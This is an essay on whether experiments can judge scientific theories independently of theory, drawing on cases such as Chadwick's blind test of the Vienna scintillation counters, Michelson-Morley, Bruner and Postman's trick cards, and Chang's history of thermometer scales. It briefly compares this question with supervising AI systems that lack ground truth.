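# Whether Experiments Give Science a Theory-Independent Arbiter

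## How an experiment is supposed to judge a theory

In a scientific experiment, researchers arrange some part of the world so that what happens next gives them evidence. Experiments are best known for testing theories. When two theories predict different outcomes in some situation, researchers bring that situation about, and the result counts in favour of one theory and against the other. Supporters of the theories don't control the result, which is why people say that in science nature decides. The physicist Richard Feynman (1963), in *Atoms in Motion*, a lecture to beginning students at Caltech, called experiment "the sole judge" of scientific truth. He accepted that unnoticed trouble with the apparatus might make an experiment misleading, but he thought such troubles trivial and "easily fixed".

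Feynman hurried past a problem that has worried philosophers for more than a century. Nobody can use a reading as evidence without assuming something about the instrument that produced it, the quantity it measures and whatever else might have affected it. Many of these assumptions come from scientific theories. So even if nobody can control the outcome of an experiment, two people with different theories could draw different conclusions from it.

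In this debate, a hypothesis is the claim that researchers test, and a theory is a connected body of such claims. An auxiliary assumption is any other claim they need to derive a prediction from the hypothesis, for example that the telescope works. Observation used to mean perceiving with the senses. Most scientific evidence now comes from instruments, and many philosophers have either extended the word to cover instrument records or dropped it and talked about data instead.

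### Reports that anyone can check

The logical empiricists, a movement of philosophers that began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s, gave the fullest defence of the idea of a neutral judge. They wanted scientists to test theories against observation reports that did not depend on any theory. Their reasons were partly political. *Theory and Observation in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009; revised by Nora Mills Boyd and James Bogen, January 2026) cites the Nazi claim that Jews and "Aryans" think in fundamentally different ways, and that German students should therefore not have to learn physics suited to Einstein and other Jews. The logical empiricists held instead that a person's culture or ethnicity has no bearing on what follows from an observation report. Unlike astrologers, quacks and dictators, who also win assent, a physicist can offer evidence that anyone may inspect.

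One proposal was that such a report should describe the observer's own experience, because people can hardly be mistaken about how things look to them. But if a colleague says how a litmus solution looked to her, nobody else can compare her experience with the one they would describe in the same words. Carl Hempel, a leading member of the movement, therefore preferred facts about physical objects that any bystander could confirm, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial or the clicking of an amplifier attached to a Geiger counter. He then divided the vocabulary of science into observational terms, which people can apply by looking, and theoretical terms.

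Nobody has drawn that line successfully. Norton (2025), himself an empiricist of sorts, complains in *The Terminal Obsession* that Hempel's analysis has no well-defined foundation without it. Critics in the 1950s and 1960s went further and argued that every observation is theory-laden, meaning that it depends on theoretical assumptions for its content, its meaning or its credibility. Norwood Russell Hanson, who coined the term in 1958, and Thomas Kuhn located some of this dependence in perception itself, because a scientist's beliefs may affect what she sees. Meaning can also depend on theory. "Mass" has one sense in Newton's mechanics and another in Einstein's, so a report that uses the word may mean different things to followers of each. Paul Feyerabend concluded that rival theories will at some stage share no observation reports. A crucial experiment, one meant to refute one of two rivals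 and thereby establish the other, would then be impossible.

The least dramatic kind of theory-ladenness, and the hardest to escape, lies in the assumptions behind a measurement. Boyd and Bogen point out that a thermometer reading is not evidence of a patient's temperature if certain claims about thermometers are false, whether or not the person taking the reading has ever thought about those claims.

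### From the world to a verdict

An experiment gets from an event in the world to a verdict on a theory by way of an instrument, a measuring scale, an observer, an analysis of the readings and an inference. Hempel's pointer on its dial comes somewhere in the middle. A simple experiment may make little use of some of these, but theory can influence each of them.

Observers may see, or at least record, what they expect. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began to study the splashes of falling drops by lighting them with a flash and drawing what he had seen. His drawings showed symmetrical splashes. When he turned to photography in 1894, the photographs showed irregular ones. He then found irregular splashes among his old drawings too, which he had set aside as accidents.

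A measuring scale turns something visible into a quantity. A person looking at a mercury thermometer sees the height of a column. To read that height as a temperature, she must assume that it varies with temperature in a regular way.

Then someone has to analyse the readings, because they seldom agree with one another. Lead melts at about 327.5 °C, but no theory of lead predicts what a particular thermometer will show in a particular experiment. When the physiologist Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, his recordings also picked up the heavy footsteps of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside. Katz could easily tell the effects of the footsteps from the activity of the nerve. In other cases researchers have less to go on, and they decide which features of the data to keep, correct or throw out based on what they believe caused them.

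Using an instrument also means relying on theories. A functional brain scanner picks up radio signals from protons in blood and tissue. Software converts the signals into estimates of how much oxygen the blood carries, and researchers then use beliefs about blood flow near active nerve cells to infer which regions of the brain were active. A mistake in any of these beliefs would make the resulting map of brain activity unreliable, however carefully people looked at it.

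The last step is the inference from a result to the theory, which depends on auxiliary assumptions. An astronomer cannot predict where a planet will appear tonight from Newton's laws alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists some of what she must add: the number of planets, their masses and the sun's, the bending of light in the atmosphere, and the effects of the telescope. If the planet appears in the wrong place, any of these assumptions may be to blame. The French physicist Pierre Duhem started from this point to argue that no experiment can refute a hypothesis in isolation.

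### Three meanings of "theory-independent"

Whether all this threatens experiment's role as a neutral judge depends on which kind of theory-independence we want. A result could be free of all theory, as the logical empiricists hoped. It could depend on some theory, but not on the one researchers are using it to test. Or it could be one that supporters of competing theories can each obtain and accept without giving up their theory.

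A doctor thinks that her patient has a bacterial infection and predicts that an antibiotic will bring the fever down within two days. Her colleague blames a virus and expects the drug to do nothing. After two days the thermometer shows 37 °C. That reading depends on theoretical claims about mercury, glass and the flow of heat from a body to a bulb, but none of those claims is about bacteria, so the reading is independent of the theory under test. The colleague also accepts the reading, because he can take the patient's temperature himself and will get the same number, though he may still say that the fever would have passed anyway.

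Peter Kosso, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998), thinks that observations may be able to test a theory as long as they are independent of that theory, even if they depend on others. The worry is that testing is circular. If scientists rely on a theory to choose their observations, describe them and justify trusting their instruments, the theory seems certain to pass its own tests. But Kosso notes that scientists have often made observations that counted against the theories they held. One explanation is that the assumptions behind an observation usually come from a theory other than the one being tested, and when they do, the test isn't circular.

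Roush (2004), in *Testability and the Unity of Science*, makes the idea exact with probabilities. Let *C* be a hypothesis about cells and *L* a claim about the lenses of the microscope that biologists use to test it. Cells and lenses have nothing to do with each other, so

P(*L* | *C*) = P(*L*).

The claim about lenses is equally probable whether or not we assume the hypothesis about cells is true. A biologist's prejudices about cells then give her no rational grounds for changing her opinion of her microscope.

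A theory is harder to test independently when it also applies to the instrument. Roush imagines using a mercury thermometer to test the hypothesis that all fluids expand when heated. Because mercury is a fluid, the hypothesis implies the assumption on which the thermometer relies, that mercury expands as it gets hotter. Kosso had earlier proposed judging independence by whether the statements used to explain the instrument overlap with those of the theory, and this test fails by that standard. Roush thinks independence depends instead on why people believe the assumption. An experimenter can check the mercury thermometer against one that uses the electrical resistance of a metal, and the case for trusting that second thermometer makes no essential use of fluids or their volumes. Her belief that mercury expands then rests on the comparison, and she would keep it whatever she came to think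 about fluids in general.

Roush's general condition runs as follows. Let *T* be the theory under test, *X* an assumption about the instrument and *B* what people already know on other grounds. The test is free of circularity if

P(*X* | *B* and *T*) = P(*X* | *B*),

that is, if *T* makes no further difference to the credibility of *X* once *B* is in place. In the mercury case the equality holds only roughly, because the hypothesis implies the assumption outright and no finite number of comparisons can give quite that much assurance. Roush also concedes that nobody can guarantee in advance that suitable background knowledge will exist for every test.

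Sometimes the instruments used to test a theory are not neutral between it and its rivals, and researchers have to work around this. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, brought them together again and looked for a shift in the pattern of bright and dark fringes as they turned the apparatus. To interpret the result, they needed to know the lengths of the arms, which they measured with a ruler. But according to the theory that became the ether theory's rival, a moving ruler shrinks along its direction of motion, so it would have had different lengths along the two arms. Any other measuring device would have had the same problem.

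The experiment was still usable because the shift that Michelson and Morley were looking for was much larger than any error from the rulers. The Earth's orbital speed is about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and the expected shift depends on the square of that ratio, roughly one part in a hundred million. Roush reports that a shrinking ruler could introduce an error only at the third or fourth power, which is at least ten thousand times smaller. The two theories disagreed about rulers, but not by enough to affect the reading, so physicists on both sides could accept the result when Michelson and Morley found no shift of the expected size.

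Norton calls his more general method for finding common ground "winding back". If the description of a result contains a term that favours one side, scientists trace the result back towards the event until they reach a stage they can describe without that term. In 1926 Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson-Morley experiment and announced that he had found the ether drift. The phrase "ether drift" is not neutral, but both camps could understand his result when it was stated as a visible movement of fringes that varied with the time of day. Both also agreed that if it was correct, it counted against Einstein, who suspected that temperature differences across the apparatus had produced it. Winding back is a good answer to Feyerabend, at least where the records survive, because scientists choosing between two theories only need words that are neutral between those two, even though a pure observation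 language may be out of reach.

A result that both sides accept does not always decide between their theories. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and he taught Antoine Lavoisier a way to measure how much of it a gas contained. The method was to let the gas into a graduated tube standing over water, add what is now called nitric oxide, and note the change in the water level. After Lavoisier gave up phlogiston, he continued to report the same levels as Priestley but took them to measure oxygen. Each man could explain the levels, so by themselves they favoured neither theory. To decide between theories, a shared result must also be one on which the theories' predictions differ.

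No measurement is free of all theory, and Boyd and Bogen doubt that anyone should want one to be. They question whether the assumptions in a result do any harm if they are correct. A number in a notebook is useless until someone has enough background knowledge to recognise it as a patient's temperature. People who don't hold the theory behind a result can also use the result. Babylonian astrologers recorded eclipses to make predictions from them, and geophysicists now use the same records to study why the Earth's day is getting longer.

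Assumptions do harm when they settle the result in advance. When Robert Millikan used drops of oil to measure the charge of the electron, he assumed that electric charge comes in equal units. He could still have found that it does not, so Boyd and Bogen consider his assumption benign. In Roush's view, a fair test of a theory must allow the theory to fail, but this is not enough, because a scientist may still use her belief in the theory as a reason to accept or dismiss the evidence about it.

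The same question comes up for people who supervise AI systems. They can easily score an answer when they have ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. They often have none for a long legal analysis or a research plan, and the system may know more about the subject than they do. Scalable oversight covers methods by which weaker judges, human or machine, try to supervise more capable AI systems. Science is the usual example of a field with ground truth, because experiments are thought to supply it. Experimental results are not free of theory, so if they do supply ground truth, it must be through independence from the theory under test or through common ground between rival theories. A supervisor without ground truth might still have one of these.

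## Flashes on a screen: whether belief changes what observers see

In the 1920s, physicists studied the atomic nucleus by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room. They placed a radioactive source near a sample of a light element, so that alpha particles from the source struck the sample's atoms. Sometimes an alpha particle knocked a proton out of a nucleus. If the proton reached the screen, which was coated with zinc sulphide, it made a flash, called a scintillation. An observer counted the flashes through a microscope, and this count was the only record of them.

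Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge did almost all of this work until 1923. Then Hans Pettersson, a Swedish oceanographer, and Gerhard Kirsch reported from the Radium Institute in Vienna that they had knocked protons out of beryllium, magnesium, lithium and silicon. Rutherford and his colleague James Chadwick had found no protons from some of these elements, and they had a theory that explained why. Rutherford pictured small satellites circling the core of certain nuclei, where an alpha particle might hit one and drive it out. Pettersson proposed that the alpha particle made the whole nucleus explode, and he expected this of every element. The number of flashes observers saw therefore mattered to each laboratory's theory.

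*The Radioactivists* (Hughes 1993), a history of the field, shows that neither side was entirely right. Cambridge suspected that the Vienna observers were mistaking stray alpha particles from the source for protons. Kirsch and Pettersson replied that one kind of flash was about six times as bright as the other, so nobody could confuse them. In March 1924 Rutherford and Chadwick, who had moved their screen out of the direct line of the source, reported protons from seven more elements, including magnesium and silicon. Rutherford also had to give up a particle he had built into his models of the nucleus, because it turned out not to exist. But Vienna kept finding protons from carbon and oxygen, while Cambridge still found practically none.

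### Chadwick's test

Chadwick went to Vienna in December 1927. One evening he watched for protons from carbon and saw none, while two of the Vienna counters found a few. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of James Chadwick by Charles Weiner* (1969), he recalled that the counters, three young women who usually worked two at a time, always knew what the experimenters had done to the apparatus. Pettersson had told him that women made more reliable counters because they would not be thinking while they watched.

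The following Monday Chadwick took charge. He left the apparatus as it was and kept the same counters, but he decided the order of the trials and did not tell them how much absorbing material stood in front of the screen. A thin absorber let through alpha particles that had bounced off the carbon. A thicker one stopped those and let through only protons, if there were any. In some trials he cut off the alpha particles altogether, so that nothing could knock a proton out of the carbon. He told Rutherford that he had run the counters "up and down the scale like a cat on a piano". Hughes prints the counts that Chadwick sent home:

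| What could reach the screen | Absorber setting | Flashes reported in each 20-second period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered alpha particles and any protons | 1.2 mm | 13, 7, 11 | 10.3 |
| Protons only | 8.3 mm | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Protons only | 14.7 mm | 3, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.8 |
| Protons only | 36.3 mm | 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| Protons only | 76.6 mm | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Nothing: alpha particles cut off | – | 1, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 2, 3 | 2.25 |

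The first row shows that the counters could see real flashes when there were many of them. In the next three rows they reported 25 flashes in fifteen periods, or about 1.7 per period. With the alpha particles cut off, they reported slightly more, 2.25 per period. The flashes that the Vienna researchers had attributed to carbon therefore appeared just as often when carbon could not have produced them.

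The numbers are small. If the flashes came at random, chance could account for the difference between 1.7 and 2.25, and the counters could have missed a real proton or so every minute among the false flashes. The three zeros are also odd, since counters who imagined two flashes every 20 seconds should not have gone a whole minute without one. Perhaps they imagined flashes only some of the time. Chadwick claimed only that the results made it doubtful that much was coming from carbon. After someone suggested that the counters' eyes had been tired, he ran a second set of trials and got the same result.

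Chadwick was sure that the women were honest and had deluded themselves, but his test could not show whether expectation had changed what they saw or what they were willing to report. They may have seen flashes that were not there, or they may have had a doubtful impression, of the kind that anyone gets after staring into the dark, and called it a flash because they thought one was due. For the physics this made no difference, because either way the counts did not measure particles, since they stayed the same when the particles were gone.

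Both sides could accept the test because it required few assumptions. Accepting that a blocked particle makes no flash did not require a view about satellites or exploding nuclei. The counters, the screen and the microscope were all from Vienna, so Pettersson could not blame Cambridge's observers or equipment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boyd and Bogen describe both parties as rejecting the data on the basis of results that each could obtain and interpret in the same way.

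Hughes thinks Chadwick won by imposing the Cambridge rules for counting on people who had got consistent results under their own. He also suggests that Stefan Meyer, the director in Vienna, was unusually ready to give way. In 1924 Meyer had helped to discredit a famous medium by having a colleague reproduce the medium's feats in a darkened room, so he knew how easily people deceive themselves in the dark. This may well explain why he yielded so fast. But Vienna's rules were worse than Cambridge's because they let the counters' knowledge affect the count, which is a fault whichever theory of the nucleus is true.

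Hughes's account of how the dispute ended is better supported. Pettersson was furious. Meyer offered to retract the results publicly, but Chadwick advised him to say nothing. Physicists elsewhere, who didn't know about the visit, continued to treat the question as open. The Cambridge physicists had their own reason for discretion, because the case for the nuclear atom rested largely on flashes that Rutherford's students had counted by eye.

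### Tycho, Kepler and the black four of hearts

The philosophers who made theory-laden perception famous were claiming something stronger than that fatigue and darkness affect observers. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho believes that the sun goes round the Earth, and Kepler believes that the Earth moves. The same light forms the same image in their eyes, yet Hanson thought that Tycho sees the sun climb while Kepler sees the horizon drop away beneath it. Hanson denied that both men first see a neutral bright disc and then interpret it, because neither is aware of interpreting anything.

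An opponent can accept most of this. If Tycho and Kepler each drew what they saw, the drawings would match, and they could use them to compare their theories. The example would count against experiment as a theory-independent arbiter only if their theories changed what they drew.

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), came closer to claiming that belief changes what observers see. He thought that scientists who share a paradigm, a settled way of posing and solving problems in their field, learn to see the world through it, and that when the paradigm changes they see different things in familiar places. He drew some of his evidence from psychology, and made famous an experiment in which Bruner and Postman showed playing cards very briefly to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe (*On the Perception of Incongruity*, 1949).

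Each student saw five cards, one at a time. Between one and four of them were trick cards with the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black four of hearts or a red six of spades. The experimenters showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student had named it correctly twice running. The student reported what she saw or thought she saw at every showing. On average, students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about one trick card in ten after a full second.

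All but one of the students reported a trick card as a normal one at least once. Some persisted in the mistake, and one called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students saw the red spades and clubs in a compromise colour, such as purple, brown or "black in red light". Others became confused, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Recognition took 360 milliseconds when a trick card came first in the series, but only 84 after two or three other trick cards. Practice with normal cards did not have this effect, so the students were probably learning to expect tricks, not just getting used to the apparatus.

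Someone who glimpses a black shape with a point might call it a spade because black pointed shapes usually are spades. That sensible guess would tell us little about how the card looked. The compromise colours are better evidence for Kuhn, because no pack contains a purple six and nobody would guess one. But Bruner and Postman had painted the red cards themselves and had not quite matched the printers' red, and 15 per cent of the students saw odd colours in the normal red cards too. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one later re-examination, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. Horner and Tung judged their findings inconsistent with the idea that people resist incongruities.

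Even if we accept the original results, they come from glimpses lasting a fraction of a second. Given longer, the students usually saw the card correctly, even though it contradicted everything they knew about playing cards. Scientists can normally look again, but the Vienna counters could not because each flash was over at once. This is one reason expectation could affect their counts so much.

### Fodor and Churchland

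Perception is cognitively penetrable if what a person believes or wants can alter what she perceives, and not only what she attends to or reports. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument that it isn't. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he proposed that the mind takes in information through specialised systems, or modules, such as one for vision and another for understanding speech. A module works fast, and the person cannot switch it off. Most importantly, it is encapsulated, meaning that it can use its own small stock of information but not the rest of what the person knows.

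Fodor's favourite example was the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards, and the line with the fins looks longer. If you measure both lines with a ruler, you will believe that they are equal. The one with the fins will still look longer, so your new belief has had no effect on your visual system.

In *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), Fodor used this to argue against Hanson and Kuhn. He agreed with them that perception involves something like inference. The image on the retina is flat and would fit many different scenes, so the visual system has to rely on assumptions to settle on one. But Fodor held that these assumptions are few and belong to the module, and that reading physics doesn't add to them. He concluded that two people with the same kind of visual system will see the same things in the same conditions,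 whatever theories they hold. They may form different beliefs about what they have seen, but they can at least agree on how it looked.

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who drew heavily on neuroscience, replied in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988). He first argued that encapsulation would not make perception neutral. If every human visual system has the same assumptions built into it, we all share the same bias, and agreement between us does not show that we see things as they are. He is right, but this should worry logical empiricists more than working scientists. Fodor was offering common ground between people with rival theories, which does not require freedom from all assumptions, and a bias that everyone shares cannot favour Tycho over Kepler.

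Churchland then attacked encapsulation itself. People who wear lenses that turn the visual field upside down are helpless at first, but after a week or two they can get about, and in some of the classic reports the world came to look more or less normal again. If even up and down can be relearned, he argued, the assumptions in the visual system are not fixed. He thought training had similar effects in ordinary life. A practised musician, for example, hears the structure of a chord where a beginner hears a single pleasant sound. He also pointed out that many nerve fibres run from higher areas of the brain back down to the areas that first process signals from the eye, and these would have no obvious use if the visual system were a sealed module.

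Fodor answered in the same issue of the journal that none of this was the kind of change Kuhn needed. The lenses do alter perception, but only after the wearer has moved around in them for days. Merely believing that one is wearing them does nothing. A visual system probably has to be adjustable in this respect, because a child's eyes and limbs change as she grows. The musician has spent years training her ear, which is different from accepting a theory of harmony. Nobody then knew what the descending fibres carried, and their existence did not show that they carried beliefs. For theory to corrupt observation in the way Kuhn feared, a scientist's perception would have to change because she had changed her mind.

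Fodor's distinction is a good one, but it gives science less protection than he suggests. Scientists train for years under people who hold particular theories, so two schools could teach their students to see differently even if no belief ever altered a perception directly. The protection then depends on whether a person can learn the skill without accepting the theory. In Rutherford's laboratory, people could. New research students took a course in an attic, where Chadwick picked out good observers, and one of them, Herbert Hirst, kept counting flashes for the physicists after transferring to the chemistry department. A rival who doubts what trained observers report can take the training, or send someone to take it, without giving up those doubts.

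### Hills, rods and backpacks

From the 1990s, psychologists reported many direct effects of belief and desire on perception, such as hills looking steeper to people carrying heavy loads. In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that none of these studies demonstrated such an effect. They listed several recurring faults. Participants might be reporting what they judged rather than what they saw, or giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. The two images in a comparison might differ in brightness or contrast. Sometimes the effect was on attention or memory rather than on perception itself.

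One of their checks relies on what they call the El Greco fallacy. El Greco painted strangely tall, thin figures, and people used to explain this by supposing that an eye defect stretched everything he saw. Such a defect can't explain the figures, because it would have stretched his view of the canvas too. The two distortions would have cancelled, and his paintings would look normal to the rest of us.

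Researchers had reported that people who hold a wide rod across their bodies see a gap between two poles as narrower, supposedly because they would find it harder to get through. The participants had indicated the gap's width on a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl instead asked people holding rods to match the gap with a second gap of the same kind. If holding a rod made gaps look narrower, both gaps would look narrower and the matches would be accurate. The participants still made their matches too narrow. A change in perception could not have produced this effect, so something else was responsible.

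The study of hills failed a simpler check. It had found that people wearing a heavy backpack gave higher estimates of a slope than people without one. Frank Durgin and colleagues (2009) suspected that the participants had worked out why they were given a backpack before being asked about a slope. Durgin's team told one group that the pack held equipment for recording their muscle activity. This group carried the same weight, but their estimates were no higher than those of people with no pack. Like Chadwick, Durgin's team kept the physical situation the same and changed what participants believed about it.

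Firestone and Scholl's article appeared with many replies. Gary Lupyan objected to their setting attention aside. He argued that if knowledge directs attention, and attention changes how things look, then knowledge has changed how things look, and it seems arbitrary not to count this. He and Emily Ward had shown people a picture to one eye while a flickering pattern in the other eye kept them from noticing it. People were better at detecting whether a picture was there when they first heard the right word, such as "pumpkin". Because the experiment included trials with no picture, the researchers could tell that people were not just readier to answer yes. Jessica Witt and colleagues cited a video game in which players judged the ball to be moving faster when their paddle was small, and claimed that this result avoided every fault on the list.

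Some of these effects may be real, but none is quite what Kuhn described. The paddle effect concerns what a person is able to do, not beliefs about the ball. The word "pumpkin" made people better at seeing a pumpkin that was actually there, a form of theory-ladenness that scientists would welcome. A critic of experiment needs a case where someone with plenty of time and a clear view sees what her theory predicts when it isn't there, and so far the evidence for that is thin.

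### Do all cultures see the same illusion?

Critics have challenged even Fodor's favourite example, the Müller-Lyer illusion. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested it in more than a dozen societies. Students in Illinois needed the line with arrowheads to be about a fifth longer before the two lines looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari seemed hardly to experience the illusion at all. The favoured explanation was that people who grow up among walls and right-angled corners learn to read such angles as signs of depth. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich argued in 2006 that these findings refute part of Fodor's picture. They agreed that knowing about the illusion doesn't remove it, but argued that upbringing might determine whether a person ever experiences it.

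In *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (2025), Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone reviewed the evidence and concluded that culture probably does not create the illusion. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.) Animals as different as fish and birds respond to it. It works with figures that contain no straight lines, and blind people experience a version of it by touch. Their most striking evidence comes from nine children in India, aged between 8 and 16, who had been blind with cataracts since birth. After surgery gave them sight, the children experienced the illusion almost immediately, before they could have learned much about how corners look. Amir and Firestone also found the old cross-cultural results inconsistent and the methods behind them weak.

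In the same year, Ivan Kroupin and colleagues reported large cultural differences in how people see other images. They compared people in Britain and the United States with people in Namibia, including Himba villagers who live in round huts. One image, the Coffer illusion, is a grid of short lines that people can see as either rectangular panels or rows of circles. Nearly all of the British and American participants saw rectangles first, while nearly all of the villagers saw circles.

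The two papers can be reconciled. The Coffer image contains both shapes, and most people who miss the circles can find them once they know to look. Kroupin's result suggests that experience affects which of two available patterns a person notices first. The Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, makes people see a difference in length that isn't there, and Amir and Firestone make a strong case that it doesn't depend on upbringing. Both results are consistent with Fodor's central claim, since in neither case did accepting a theory change what anyone saw.

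### Priestley, Lavoisier and the meaning of a water level

Kuhn also claimed that theories help determine what the words in an observation report mean. This claim does not depend on whether belief changes what observers see. He and Feyerabend called theories incommensurable when scientists have no common language in which to state and compare everything the theories claim.

Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about what burning is, which makes them a good test of both of Kuhn's ideas. By Kuhn's reasoning about perception, they should have had different visual experiences when they watched the same experiment. Their records contain no evidence of this. They agreed about the water levels in Priestley's gas test, even after Lavoisier had given up phlogiston. Boyd and Bogen add in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the two men gave similar figures for how long a mouse lived,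 or a candle burned, in a closed jar.

Priestley and Lavoisier did use different vocabularies. Priestley called the gas that Lavoisier named oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air that had lost its phlogiston and could therefore absorb much more from a burning candle. Lavoisier could not translate this into his own terms, since he thought there was no phlogiston to remove. But the two could still correct each other. The chemist James Bryant Conant, in his history of the controversy, describes how both studied the gas given off by heated red mercury oxide in 1775. In Priestley's test, nitric oxide combines with oxygen to form a gas that dissolves in water, so the volume shrinks. With the usual dose of nitric oxide, the new gas shrank about as much as ordinary air, so Priestley at first took it for something similar.

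Then Priestley noticed that a candle would still burn in the gas left over after the test. When he added more nitric oxide, the gas shrank again, because the usual dose had run out before the oxygen did. Lavoisier had made the same mistake and had already announced that the gas was ordinary air in a very pure state. Priestley pointed out the error in print, and Lavoisier revised his account. The two men still explained the measurement differently, since Priestley believed in phlogiston, the theory Lavoisier was about to overthrow.

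Kuhn later weakened his claim. By the 1980s he held that incommensurability is local, meaning that only a small group of terms that depend on one another for their meaning, such as "phlogiston" and its relatives, resists translation, while most of the language stays shared. On that view, "the water rose two inches" keeps its meaning when the theory changes. Communication still suffered, because Lavoisier had to learn how Priestley used his words before he could argue with him. But people can learn a rival's language without believing what the rival says.

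Many disputes about evidence aren't about words. If two anatomists disagree about a dark spot in a photograph of tissue, the question is usually whether the stain or a structure in the cell caused it. They may mean the same thing by "dark spot". Boyd and Bogen suspect that philosophers exaggerated the problem of meaning because they thought of testing as a relation between sentences, when much of what scientists compare is pictures, graphs and tables.

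### If perception is penetrable

If Churchland was right that belief sometimes alters what people see, how much this harms science depends on what observers have to judge by eye. Differences in perception did matter in nineteenth-century astronomy. Observers pressed a button when they saw a star cross a wire in the telescope, and their times varied because they perceived and reacted differently. No theory of the stars could predict this variation, and astronomers had to treat it as another source of error.

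Scientists now rely much less on their own eyes. Instruments record most scientific data, and a person reading a number off a screen has a clear view and plenty of time. Even Feyerabend pointed out that scientists could test a theory against instrument output just as well as against records of what people perceived. If so, an argument based on the weakness of human perception cannot undermine experiment in general.

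Theory can still influence what people record. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian, who thinks of it as a stone struggling to fall, measures its weight, how high it was raised and how long it takes to come to rest. Galileo measures the length of the string, the angle and the time of each swing. Both could be perfectly accurate, yet neither would have recorded what the other needed. This may be the most lasting part of Kuhn's case, because a camera or a sensor also records only what someone has pointed it at. The usual remedy is to go back and take the missing measurement, but this is impossible when an event happens only once.

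Hiding the conditions from the person making the judgement is still useful when no one is counting flashes by eye. Physicists who analyse data by computer now often hide the final answer from themselves until they have fixed their method. The people who counted scintillations lost their jobs within a few years of Chadwick's visit, as laboratories turned to electrical counters and to cloud chambers, in which particles leave visible tracks. Hughes reports that the new methods proved as troublesome as the old one. Expectations about carbon don't affect when an electrical counter clicks, but it also clicks when nothing from the carbon has reached it, so someone has to decide which clicks to attribute to the carbon.

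## Thermometers: building a scale with nothing to check it against

Chadwick could test the Vienna counters because he knew when there were no particles for them to see. The people who made the first thermometers had no such check. They couldn't compare a doubtful thermometer with a better one, as we can today, because none existed yet.

Suppose an instrument maker puts mercury in one glass tube, alcohol in a second and water in a third. She stands them in melting ice and marks each level 0, then in boiling water and marks each level 100, and divides the space between the marks into a hundred equal degrees. The thermometers now agree at both ends of the scale, but not in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the 2004 book of that name by the philosopher Hasok Chang, gives their readings side by side:

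| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Chang calls her difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, after the Greek word for law. She wants to know the temperature, *X*, which she cannot observe directly, but she can observe *Y*, the height of a liquid in a tube. To infer *X* from *Y* she needs a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*), and by spacing her degrees equally she has assumed that *f* is a straight line. To test this assumption she would have to compare heights with temperatures, but she can only get the temperatures from a thermometer, and every thermometer relies on an assumption of the same kind.

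She could settle the argument by defining temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads. Mercury would then expand evenly by definition, and it would make no sense to ask whether it really does. Many early investigators wanted more than a definition, because they thought temperature was a real property of things and that at most one of the three thermometers could measure it correctly.

### Touch, thermoscopes and boiling water

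Before instruments, people judged heat by touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The fluid in a thermoscope, a tube with no numbers on it, settles at the same level anywhere in the lukewarm water. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of a cave, which we might think is warmer in winter than in summer until a thermoscope shows the opposite.

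People first trusted thermoscopes because the fluid usually rose when things felt hotter, yet they later let thermoscopes overrule their sense of touch. Chang argues that a new standard has to respect the old one, but only as far as is plausible. It must agree with the old standard often enough to count as measuring the same thing, and people can then use it to correct the old standard's particular mistakes.

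He calls this process epistemic iteration and defines it as creating successive stages of knowledge, each building on the one before, "in order to enhance the achievement of certain epistemic goals", such as consistency or precision. No stage has to be certain, and people may discover at a later stage that an earlier one was partly wrong. Researchers do something similar when they use an AI system's answers to find mistakes in the test that scores it.

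The next stage was to add numbers, and for this thermometer makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his instruments by his own standard. The NYU slides list some of the proposed fixed points: melting butter, congealing aniseed oil, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water a person could bear to keep a hand in. A thermoscope, which has no numerical scale, is enough to rule out the worst of these, because if the fluid stops at a different mark each time, the point is not fixed.

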